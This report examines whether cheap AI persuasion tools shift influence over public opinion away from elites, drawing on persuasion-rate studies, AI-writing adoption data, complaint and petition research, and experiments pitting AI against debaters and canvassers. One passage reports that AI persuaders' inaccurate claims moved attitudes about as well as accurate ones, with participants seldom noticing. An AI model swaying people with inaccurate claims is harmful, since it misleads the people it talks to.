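# Does cheap access to persuasion tools change who controls public opinion?

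## What persuasion requires and what it means to control public opinion

Public opinion is the spread of views in a population about politics, policy and public figures. Governments, parties, companies and movements try to change it, and for most of the past century doing so on a large scale meant hiring speechwriters, advertising agencies, pollsters and press officers. Generative AI has made much of that work cheap. This could shift influence over public opinion from the elites who could always pay for it to ordinary people, scam artists and fringe movements, or elites could keep their influence and perhaps gain more.

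People worried about powerful persuaders long before computers existed. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, traces one side of the argument to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of those in power. Edward Bernays took the other side in 1928, defending propaganda by arguing that even distorted messages often carry information.

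### Elites, scam artists and fringe movements

Elites are governments, parties, large companies, major media and very rich individuals, who can pay for professional communication and have institutional reach. Scam artists deceive people of any political view to take their money or data. Fringe movements are organised groups with views far from majority opinion and no regular access to major institutions. Ordinary people are everyone else.

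The first of these definitions depends on means, the second on purpose, and the third on both views and access, so one actor can fit two of them. For example, a billionaire who thinks vaccines are a plot and can pay for agencies and airtime is an elite with unusual opinions. If the campaign changes minds, that is elite influence, even though the idea is a fringe one. The spread of a fringe idea can therefore be mistaken for levelling, a narrowing of the gap in persuasion capacity between elites and everyone else, when a very rich person paid for it.

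A fringe party becomes an elite once it wins office and has ministers, public money and reporters who have to cover it, whatever it still says about the establishment. A party with a few seats and no share in government is harder to classify. "Regular access" is a matter of degree, and reasonable people could class such a party either way. A minister who collects donations for a fake charity counts as a scam artist in that activity and as an elite in the rest of the job.

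### The four components of persuasion capacity

Persuasion capacity, an actor's ability to change what others believe or do by communicating, has four parts. Production is making the message, which includes writing, design, translation, testing and live conversation. Distribution is getting the message to people who pay attention to it. Credibility is the audience's willingness to believe the source. Organisation is the ability to keep people and money directed at the same goal, so that those who are persuaded go on to vote, donate or fill a public meeting.

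Suppose a retired advertising copywriter wants to stop the town council from closing the library, and writes a better leaflet than anything the council's press office puts out. The leaflet goes to only forty neighbours, most of whom have never heard of the copywriter, and nobody is available to knock on doors or attend the council vote. The copywriter is strong only in production, so a second leaflet of the same quality would not help much.

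Political scientists have long held that persuasion takes more than a message. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, argued that new information changes a person's policy preferences when the person receives it, understands it, and finds it relevant, credible and at odds with earlier beliefs. They compared answers to 80 pairs of identical poll questions, asked about three months apart on average, and coded American network television news from before and between the polls by who was speaking and which side they took. One mildly favourable commentary by a journalist was associated with a shift in opinion of more than four percentage points, a story about experts or research with about three points, and a story about the president with about three-tenths of a point. Opinion tended to move against the positions interest groups took. Page and colleagues did not believe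 that the commentators had such power on their own; the commentaries may reflect a wider elite consensus or the slant of the coverage around them.

One of their cases is an example of distribution without credibility. In 1979 President Carter, with approval at 43% and falling, tried to rally support for the SALT II arms treaty. Few people could reach more Americans, but retired generals and arms experts testified against the treaty, and public support fell.

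Ordinary people are fairly persuasive when someone else provides the audience. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote political arguments for other members of the public. About 30% of the attempts succeeded, and around 11% caused backlash, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from measurement error. However, the writers did not have to find their readers, which takes most of the effort outside an experiment.

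Organisation gets less attention than the other components, probably because it is less visible in any single message. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, the political scientist John Zaller (2012) puts it near the centre of American politics. He came to see parties as coalitions of "policy demanders", interest groups and activists who band together to nominate candidates committed to their causes. They want a majority from voters, by any means that fits their agendas, and do not much mind whether the voters care about the same things.

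### Measuring persuasion

A campaign that shifts an election by one point may have convinced a tiny share of the people it reached or a very large one. It depends on how many it reached and how many agreed already. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced the persuasion rate to separate these things. It is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those not already inclined that way:

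f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of people who take the action being studied, such as voting for a party, in places with more and less exposure to the message. The shares who receive the message in those places are eT and eC, and y0 is the share who would have taken the action without the message.

Suppose a partisan radio station opens. In towns near the transmitter, 50% of people listen and the station's party wins 46% of the vote. In towns further away, 20% listen and the party wins 43%. The outcomes differ by 3 points and exposure differs by 30 points, so the first fraction is 0.10. Nobody can directly observe y0, the share who would have voted for the party without the station, because even the far towns have listeners. But we can work it out from the same numbers. If full exposure adds 10 points, then 20% exposure added 2 points to the party's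 43% in the far towns, and 41% would have voted for it anyway. That leaves 59% to persuade, and dividing 0.10 by 0.59 gives about 17%.

Of 100 voters near the transmitter, 41 already supported the party and 59 did not. About half of those 59 listened. If 17% of those listeners switched to the party, it gained 5 votes, for a total of 46.

The first real use of the measure was in DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News. The channel entered American cable markets in 1996, and by 2000 some towns had it while similar neighbours did not, largely because of the timing of deals with cable companies. Across 9,256 towns, the study found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. The persuasion rate this implies depends on who counts as a viewer. If a viewer is anyone who recalls watching in the past week, Fox News convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican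 audience to vote Republican. If a viewer must have watched for a full half hour according to a weekly diary, the figure is 11 to 28%. The same votes can therefore support either a modest rate or a very large one, so a persuasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing how exposure was measured.

The formula also need not give the true rate for any actual population when people differ in how persuadable they are, as Jun and Lee (2018) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. Researchers who lack y0 often approximate it with yC, which can produce a rate above 100%. Economists have since refined the measure, and *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) still treats it as a central object of study across fields.

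Despite its faults, the rate helps separate the components. Distribution is part of the exposure terms, while production and credibility affect f itself. Organisation can matter a great deal even when the wording stays fixed, as a 1998 field experiment in New Haven suggests. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that canvassers who went door to door urging people to vote had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for mailers with the same content. Writing the text was the cheap part in both cases, but the canvass also needed people willing to spend their evenings going door to door.

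### Four senses of control

"Control of public opinion" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The most familiar sense of controlling public opinion is **changing what people think**, as when more voters favour a tax after a campaign than before it. Persuasion rates are relevant to this sense, at least when the new opinion leads to a new action.

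Another is **choosing which issues people think about**, or agenda-setting, which a broadcaster can do without lying. Communication researchers long ago gave up the "hypodermic needle" model, in which media inject opinions into the audience, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) notes that the field now favours smaller, more indirect effects such as this one. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested agenda-setting by getting Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. In an interview for *Priority Theme Spotlight*, published by the research network EGAP, they explain that CNN was giving much more time to COVID and election integrity, while Fox News concentrated on race and protests. The viewers who switched were far less likely to rate the issues Fox News emphasised as important.

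Control can also mean **shaping what people believe others think**. Astroturfing does this by making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous public support. Sockpuppets are accounts run under false identities to make a view seem independently held. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that people already misjudge how common various views and groups are, and that they tend to conform to those around them. Making a view look like the majority's can therefore lead enough people to adopt it that it becomes the majority view.

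The last sense of control is **keeping rivals from being heard**. Censorship does this directly. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, describe a less direct form in American foreign policy, where the news depends heavily on official sources and officials have at times distorted the facts, as they did over the Tonkin Gulf incident and the war in Vietnam. Page and Shapiro found fewer blatant deceptions on domestic matters, where more people have their own access to the facts.

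An actor can have one kind of control without the others. A government may silence its critics without changing what people privately think, and a newspaper may decide what the country argues about even though most of its readers vote against its advice.

### Why full control is rare

The evidence that political leaders shape opinion is strong. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argued that most people have few fixed attitudes on specific issues. They receive messages from elites, accept those that suit their loyalties and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that voters often pick a politician for other reasons, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that politician's policies as their own. The pattern held in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections.

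Gabriel Lenz illustrated the idea with a survey in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. Among respondents who knew where the parties stood on abortion, 74% of those who wanted it always legal approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, against 14% of those who wanted it never legal. The two subjects are unrelated, so Lenz concludes that people were changing their opinions to match their candidate's. A single survey can't quite establish that. Zaller points out that surveys taken at one point in time are generally compatible with several explanations, including shared values that drive both answers. The book's interviews with the same people at different times are better evidence.

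This gives a leader less power than it first appears. Looking back twenty years after his 1992 book, Zaller concluded from Lenz's results that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". He also thought the book had neglected opinions that elites cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism. Leaders often follow these opinions. In 1963, President Kennedy acted on the belief that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to the communists, although polls at the time did not show such strong feeling.

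Followers also keep listening to the other side. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages, in which some Americans learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the argument they were shown. The leader's position influenced them, but MIT Sloan quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that it did not make them ignore or discount the opposing argument. Kalla and Broockman find in *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* that campaigns change minds more readily when party labels are absent, as in primaries and ballot measures.

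Collective opinion is harder to move than this might suggest. Page and Shapiro collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, collective opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points. Of the 556 significant changes, nearly half were smaller than 10 points, and most followed wars, economic shifts, slow social change or new information in the news. The 6-point threshold is crude because it ignores actual sample sizes, as Barabas objected in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, so some smaller changes may be real. But the study would have to have missed many small changes before its data showed a public that is easily swayed. *The Rational Public?*, a study of Canadian polls from 1941 to 2001, found about the same stability there, though it attributes some of it to complacency.

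Voters can follow their leaders while public opinion as a whole barely moves, probably in large part because there is more than one leader. If one party's supporters follow their leaders towards a policy while the other party's supporters follow theirs away from it, many people change their minds but the national total hardly shifts. An elite that wanted to move the total would need its rivals to agree with it or fall silent, and both seldom happen in competitive politics. Stability is weaker evidence against control in the fourth sense, since a public that only ever hears one account of events would look stable too.

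Cost has been the other obstacle. Kunievsky (2025) observes in *Polarization by Design* that school curricula, public broadcasting and propaganda campaigns are slow, coarse and expensive to adjust, so even powerful governments have had to accept much of public opinion as they found it. But his theoretical model also assumes that an elite needs only a majority, and that moving a few people is much cheaper than moving many. If the public splits 47 to 53 on a question, a shift of 4 points is enough to reverse the majority. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, which was small compared with the general swing to the party that year but probably decided the presidency.

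## The case that cheap persuasion shifts influence to ordinary people

Cost has limited what governments and parties can do to public opinion, and it has limited everyone else far more. A party that finds speechwriters expensive can still hire a few, while a tenants' association usually can't hire any. People who expect AI to shift influence towards ordinary people start from this difference. Their argument has four steps:

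1. Skilled communication was expensive, because it took the time of trained people.
2. The price kept most people from trying to persuade the public.
3. AI brings the price close to zero.
4. Influence therefore spreads to people who could not afford it before.

Few people dispute that skilled communication was expensive. In *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the example of lobbyists, who rely on decades of experience and whose expertise is "limited, and therefore expensive".

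The claim about AI's price is also well supported, at least for writing. Schneier and Sanders compare ChatGPT with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election with hundreds of employees and a reported budget of millions of dollars. A chatbot could imitate much of that work without the staff or the budget. Cheap text also has to be persuasive, but developers can improve it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 76,977 people on how post-training and prompting make language models more persuasive.

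It is less certain that price kept people out of public debate. Some people stay silent because they are busy, are afraid of their neighbours, or know nobody who cares about the issue, and free copywriting solves none of these problems.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from cheap messages to influence. Cheap messages give ordinary people more influence only if they were held back by the difficulty of producing messages, rather than by a lack of distribution, credibility or organisation. Newcomers must also gain more than those who were already persuading the public, or the gap between them won't narrow. This is plausible for writing, since someone without a speechwriter gains more from a free writing tool than a minister who already has several speechwriters.

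### Hope and fear from the same premises

Cheap persuasion tools could give influence to citizens, small charities and candidates without much money, but also to liars and extremists. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024) that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors" to achieve the goals they always had. A challenger who can't pay for advertisements, a jingle or a team to talk with voters can now compete with a well-funded incumbent. A foreign intelligence service whose staff don't write the target country's language well can also now produce disinformation that reads like a native speaker's.

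The political scientist David Altman makes a similar two-sided forecast about referendums that citizens start themselves. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), Altman expects AI to make such votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting the laws, helping to mobilise supporters and tailoring the appeals. But Altman also warns, in a passage quoted by the Journal of Democracy, of AI "flooding the public square with synthetic persuasion" and overpowering traditional civil society. That includes many of the small groups that the optimists have in mind.

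The hopeful and alarming versions of this argument rest on the same premises, so it is hard to accept one and dismiss the other. If a chatbot can help a local food bank win support, it should also help local extremists. Anyone who thinks the danger of AI propaganda is mostly hype should likewise expect chatbots to do little for the food bank.

Even so, cheap persuasion tools probably save more for astroturfers than for honest advocates. A tenants' association needs one good letter under its own name, but someone running sockpuppets needs thousands, each different enough to seem written by a separate person. Before chatbots, bulk text was already easy to produce, but convincing variety was harder. Schneier and Sanders mention at least a million automatically drafted comments on a US net neutrality proposal in 2017, and a Harvard undergraduate who sent the government 1,001 comments on a Medicaid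 issue in 2019 as a test. Burtell and Woodside point out that the Chinese government is thought to enlist people to post in its favour, and that automation could provide an army of impersonators much more cheaply.

### Forecasts of who will gain

Schneier and Sanders imagine software that works out which members of Congress have the most leverage over a bill, who influences those members, and what to write to them and when. Anyone could have access to such a program, including people who can't afford an experienced lobbyist. They write that, with luck, it might revitalise democracy by "giving this kind of lobbying power to the powerless". Some of the people who describe this opportunity doubt that ordinary people will be the main winners.

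They then conclude that the biggest institutions will probably use it most successfully. Lobbying still requires insiders with access to the legislature, as well as money. A chatbot can identify the politician who should receive a campaign contribution, but a human has to supply the cash. Overall, they forecast that AI lobbying will probably make "the already influential and powerful even more so".

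Burtell and Woodside are less definite. They argue that AI may alter who has persuasive power, much as the internet favoured politicians who could use it well, and they list four things that would decide the outcome:

- **Money.** If companies sell AI persuasion as a service, money might be the only thing an actor needs to persuade large audiences.
- **Expertise.** If no such service exists, perhaps because regulators have stopped it, access to AI experts becomes a significant advantage.
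- **Data.** Personal data could become even more useful for persuasion, to the disadvantage of organisations that lack it.
- **Regulation.** Export controls could hold back some countries, and a ban on commercial use could shift persuasive power towards states and criminals.

The list supports the idea that persuasive power will shift, but it gives little reason to think it will shift towards ordinary people, because elites usually have more money, data and expert staff. However, expertise has turned out to matter less than it might have, at least for writing. By late 2023, a person could get an AI-written petition just by typing a short description of the cause into a web form.

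In a more recent forecast, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) accept that content has become easy to produce but doubt that much persuasion will follow. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing behaviour. Most people, they predict, will still consume little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They expect larger effects from state control over AI development, which could let a regime build its preferred narratives into the technology, and from the way AI "relaxes constraints on monitoring and production for lower-capacity actors".

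That last expectation is close to the levelling argument, but a lower-capacity actor may not be an ordinary person. It could also be an understaffed security ministry, which has more use for monitoring than a food bank does.

### Who uses the tools

If AI has removed a barrier, people who used to struggle with formal writing should be among its users. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for AI text in 687,241 consumer complaints, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job adverts and 15,919 United Nations press releases. Their method estimates the share of AI text in each collection rather than labelling individual documents.

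| Kind of text | Estimated AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about financial companies | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | about 16% | September 2024 |
| Job adverts, all firms | 3–4% | 2023 |
| Job adverts, small firms | 6–10% | July 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | 13.7% | third quarter of 2024 |

Small firms used AI in their job adverts more than large ones did, and the youngest small firms used it most. Those founded after 2015 reached 10 to 15% in some types of job, while those founded before 1980 mostly stayed below 5%. In the complaints, the share was a little higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere). This is unusual, because new technology has generally reached educated people first. The share was still higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than in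 the rest (10.9%).

These figures show that ordinary people took up AI writing quickly, but not that they took it up more than organisations did, since corporate press releases have the highest share. The education gap is modest and is measured between areas, so the complainants using AI in a less educated area could be its better educated residents. Adoption seemed to level off by 2024, when the data end, but Liang and colleagues note that this may be because text from newer models is harder to detect.

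In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected the names of 12,977 candidates for American federal, state and local offices from 2023 to 2025. They ran the candidate websites, emails and X posts they could find through AI detectors. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images, and use rose over the period. They then scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content).

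Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on AI use, as Persily's account would predict. But campaigns with about $238,000 scored nearly 4% higher than campaigns with about $20,000, after adjusting for incumbency, party and type of office. Both differences are small in absolute terms; the gap between incumbents and challengers is 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1. A lack of money doesn't seem to keep candidates from using AI, but poor campaigns haven't used it more than rich ones either.

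A poorly funded campaign might still benefit more than a rich one from the same amount of AI use. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not measure whether AI content won anyone votes. Their detectors also miss some AI content. They found none from 48% of the 129 candidates whose expense reports listed AI tools, although many of those tools were for outreach or logistics. Free tools don't appear in expense reports.

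Free tools also don't cover the cost of reaching an audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 election cycle, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. A candidate with $20,000 can make such an ad but can't afford to air it on television very often.

### Complaints to financial companies

The best evidence that ordinary people gain from AI writing comes from complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. Americans can send these complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator that requires the company to respond. The company decides whether to offer relief, such as a refund or a corrected record.

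Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as likely AI only if a detector gave it a score of at least 99%. By this strict standard, the share of likely AI complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% at the end of the period. Companies granted relief for 49.3% of the likely AI complaints after ChatGPT's release and 39.9% of the likely human ones.

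People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so this gap may not be due to AI alone. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used how many households in each complainant's zip code have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. Both predict who writes with AI, and neither should affect the company's decision in any other way once the analysis adjusts for things like income, education and the subject of the complaint. They estimated that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

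They also checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no sign that the two facts predicted relief then. This makes the estimate more credible, but it would still be wrong if companies began treating those neighbourhoods differently after 2022 for some other reason.

Other things being equal, people who adopted AI would have been less likely than non-adopters to get relief without it. Shin and colleagues therefore call the technology an "equalizer", and this is probably the clearest case of levelling in the research so far.

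Experiments suggest that the benefit comes from presentation. Shin and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make real complaints clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling the complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, both with the general public and with people who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, which used new complaints and kept the edited and original versions the same length, the gain was only 0.17 points, so some of the earlier effect may have come from length.

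### Petitions to the public

Petitions are a closer test of influence on public opinion than complaints, because a petitioner needs support from strangers, while a complainant has to convince only one company. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org added in 2023. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia, so the researchers could compare changes in petitions in those three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access.

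The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and raised its reading level by a grade and a half. Before the tool, the most common verbs in petition titles were short, like "stop" and "let", but afterwards "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Petitions also became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from the AI period to be much better written and much more persuasive.

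But the petitions did no better. The share that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. The interval is too wide to show whether the tool did harm, but it makes a substantial benefit unlikely. The tool also did not help petitions reach ten signatures, which only 39% did in the main study period.

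The same thing happened to people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who wrote their first without the tool and their second with access to it, the share who got a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Second petitions tend to do worse, but the drop was smaller and not statistically significant among people who had no access either time. Writers whose first petition had failed, who should have had the most to gain, did no better with AI than without it.

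The number of people writing petitions didn't rise either. This counts against the idea that the difficulty or expense of writing well had kept people from taking part. It isn't decisive, because posting a petition was already free and a hundred words were enough. The difficulty or expense of writing a planning appeal or a television script might have deterred far more people.

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lack of results. The AI may have polished the text without adding substance, and the titles did become less specific. Readers may have suspected that a machine wrote it, although nothing on the site indicated this during the eleven weeks. Or petitioners may have felt that the petition was less their own and made less effort to share it. The last explanation seems the most promising, since petitions depend heavily on promotion outside the site, but we can't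 tell from the study which is right. Better models alone are unlikely to change the result, because the raters already found the 2023 petitions more persuasive.

The contrast with the financial complaints is probably due to the audience. A complaint goes to a company that has to respond and can grant what the customer wants, so the customer doesn't need an organisation to distribute it. A petition's author has to find readers, as a campaign to change public opinion would, and those readers are free to ignore it. The levelling argument is therefore more convincing for complaints, appeals and public consultations, where someone has to deal with submissions, than for public opinion. Even when a customer wins back a fee, the complaint changes the bank's decision without changing what other people think about banks.

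The advantage in complaints may also shrink. Shin and colleagues expect companies to adapt as the practice spreads, and their data end when about a tenth of complaints were likely written with AI. On Change.org, good writing predicted a petition's success before the tool arrived. Afterwards the link weakened, and by some measures it reversed.

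## The reply that elites already had professional communicators

Recent experiments suggest that AI now writes better than some professionals. This casts doubt on two conclusions people draw from the fact that elites have long employed good writers. Many think it obvious that elites therefore gain less from free writing tools than ordinary people do, while others conclude that cheap writing tools will change very little.

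### What elites already buy

A ministry or a large company usually has press officers to write its announcements and deal with reporters, and speechwriters for its leaders. It can hire pollsters to test which arguments work before it spends money on them, and agencies to design and place its advertisements. Lobbyists take its case directly to legislators.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts press officers as public relations specialists, who held about 314,500 jobs in 2025 (*Public Relations Specialists*). Not all of them work for elites. Schools and colleges employ 14% of them, and civic and professional associations employ 7%. Their median pay is $74,750 a year, so a group with $100,000 could hire one but would have little left for anything else.

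Besides writing well, these specialists get stories into the news. Many newspaper stories and broadcast reports start with them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they don't pay for the coverage. A press officer who knows which reporter covers hospitals can place a story that an equally good writer without contacts can't.

Reporters have also become scarce compared with the people pitching stories to them, though it is hard to say how scarce. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026) compares two official datasets. Company payrolls showed 7.2 PR specialists per journalist in 2025, up from 1.8 in 1999, but a census survey of households found only 1.8 in 2024. BuzzStream attributes the difference to freelancers, who are not on payrolls, but freelancers can't explain all of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* includes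 the self-employed and still lists only 49,300 journalists in 2024, while the census survey found about 87,000. The survey also found far fewer PR specialists than employers reported. Employers and workers probably describe the same jobs differently.

Elites buy advertising space too. AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising, projects $11.6 billion of American political advertising for the 2026 election cycle, compared with $8.9 billion for the 2022 midterms and $11.2 billion for the 2024 presidential cycle. Broadcast television accounts for 48% of the projected total, or about $5.6 billion. The Desk's *Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates* (2026) reports that spending had passed $6 billion by August, and that each of the four biggest owners of television stations had received more political advertising money than all of AM and FM radio.

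### Two conclusions from the same premise

If elites already had all the good writing they could use, nearly all the benefit of cheap writing goes to people who had no speechwriter, such as the poorly funded challenger Persily describes, and the gap between them and elites narrows.

But perhaps elites were influential because of their access, money and reputation, and could also afford good writing. In that case, giving everyone else good writing would change little. A tenants' association, for example, could get a well-written speech for free and still lack an audience. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that the main bottleneck for AI misinformation is getting people to see it.

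Both conclusions can be true, because outsiders might receive almost all of the benefit of cheap writing tools even if that benefit is very small. The AI-assisted petitions on Change.org fit this description, since they were better written but no more successful. Better writing helped more in complaints to financial companies, which had to respond.

However, elites probably did have a use for more communication. Professional campaigners are using AI to speed up traditional electioneering, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, and companies quickly adopted it for press releases. Some of this may only cut costs without making messages more convincing, but a campaign that saves money on writing can spend it on something else.

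### An invented budget

In a hypothetical example, an elite group has $10 million and spends 10% of it on production. A fringe group has $100,000 and spends 60% on production, because a good advertisement costs about the same for everyone and so takes up more of a small budget. Both spend the rest on distribution. AI then cuts production costs by 90%, and each group runs a larger campaign with the same mix of production and distribution as before.

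The elite group used to spend $1 million on production and $9 million on distribution. Production now costs $100,000, so the same campaign costs $9.1 million, and $10 million buys about 1.1 times as much as before. The fringe group's old campaign now costs $46,000, with $6,000 for production and $40,000 for distribution, so its $100,000 buys about 2.17 times as much. In general, when production costs fall by 90%, a budget buys 1 / (1 − 0.9s) times as much as before, where s is the share that used to go on production.

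| | Elite group | Fringe group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | $100,000 | 100:1 | $9.9 million |
| After AI, at the old prices | $10.99 million | $217,000 | about 51:1 | about $10.8 million |

The gap has narrowed as a ratio but grown in dollars. Which matters more depends on what the groups are trying to do. If they are arguing against each other, and people are influenced by the balance of what they see, the ratio is more important, and the fringe group's share of the campaigning has risen from 1% to nearly 2%. If each group just wants as many votes as possible, and $10 of campaigning at the old prices wins one vote, then AI brings the elite group about 99,000 more votes and the fringe group about 12,000.

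The result depends heavily on the 10% and 60% shares spent on production. If both groups had spent the same share, the ratio would have stayed at 100:1 however cheap AI became. Even free production would only lower it to about 44:1, because the fringe group would still have to pay for distribution.

The calculation also leaves out the elite group's opponents, who get the same discount on production and can all put their savings into airtime too. Television stations have a limited number of slots to sell before an election, so prices would probably rise, and the fringe group's extra money would buy less than the table suggests.

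Attention is limited too. People who get twice as many leaflets don't spend twice as long reading them, and political material has to compete with entertainment, as the Reuters Institute points out. Voters who have already seen the elite group's advertisement thirty times may not respond to the thirty-first, which makes the group's extra spending less useful. But if everyone produces more, people may also be less likely to notice a group they have never heard of.

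Finally, the example assumes that AI does the same work as professionals for less money. If AI does better work, the elite group benefits from that as well as from the savings.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Each participant exchanged typed messages with a human or AI persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues. Participants rated their attitude to it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

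The human opponents included ordinary people, but the researchers also recruited winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and 56 debaters of world championship standard. The experts had time to prepare and could win bonuses of £1,000.

Across the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group, and the debaters were still 6 points less persuasive than the AI. No individual human was more persuasive than the AI.

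In the second experiment, 43 debaters received a coaching tool. They could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The coached debaters were almost exactly as persuasive as an AI restricted to roughly their speed and message length. The unrestricted AI replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the coached debaters took 110 seconds and wrote 59 words. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it became 4.2 points less persuasive.

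Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could provide. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12, and groups of persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were wrong.

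The experiment may also have understated what professional staff can do. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, but that stopped the humans from using prepared answers. A campaign's texting team could have a good reply ready for each common objection. That would save much of the typing, although it might not close the gap.

The third experiment tested 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, with prizes for doing well. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI did.

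The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, a charity the researchers chose to suit the canvassers. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus, and so did Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

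The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but that multiple is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers were also typing, while most of their experience presumably came from talking to people.

The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants in the charity experiment gave when they received another £1. A campaign would probably get much more from a conversation in the week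 before a vote than from one months earlier.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Campaigns spend heavily on advertisements, which are not conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people.

In an experiment run in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate made the case for immigrants. Others exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Each of the four models tested raised support more than the video did.

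Chen and colleagues' comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they borrowed the result of an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier study, which used an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute their different result to improvements in AI.

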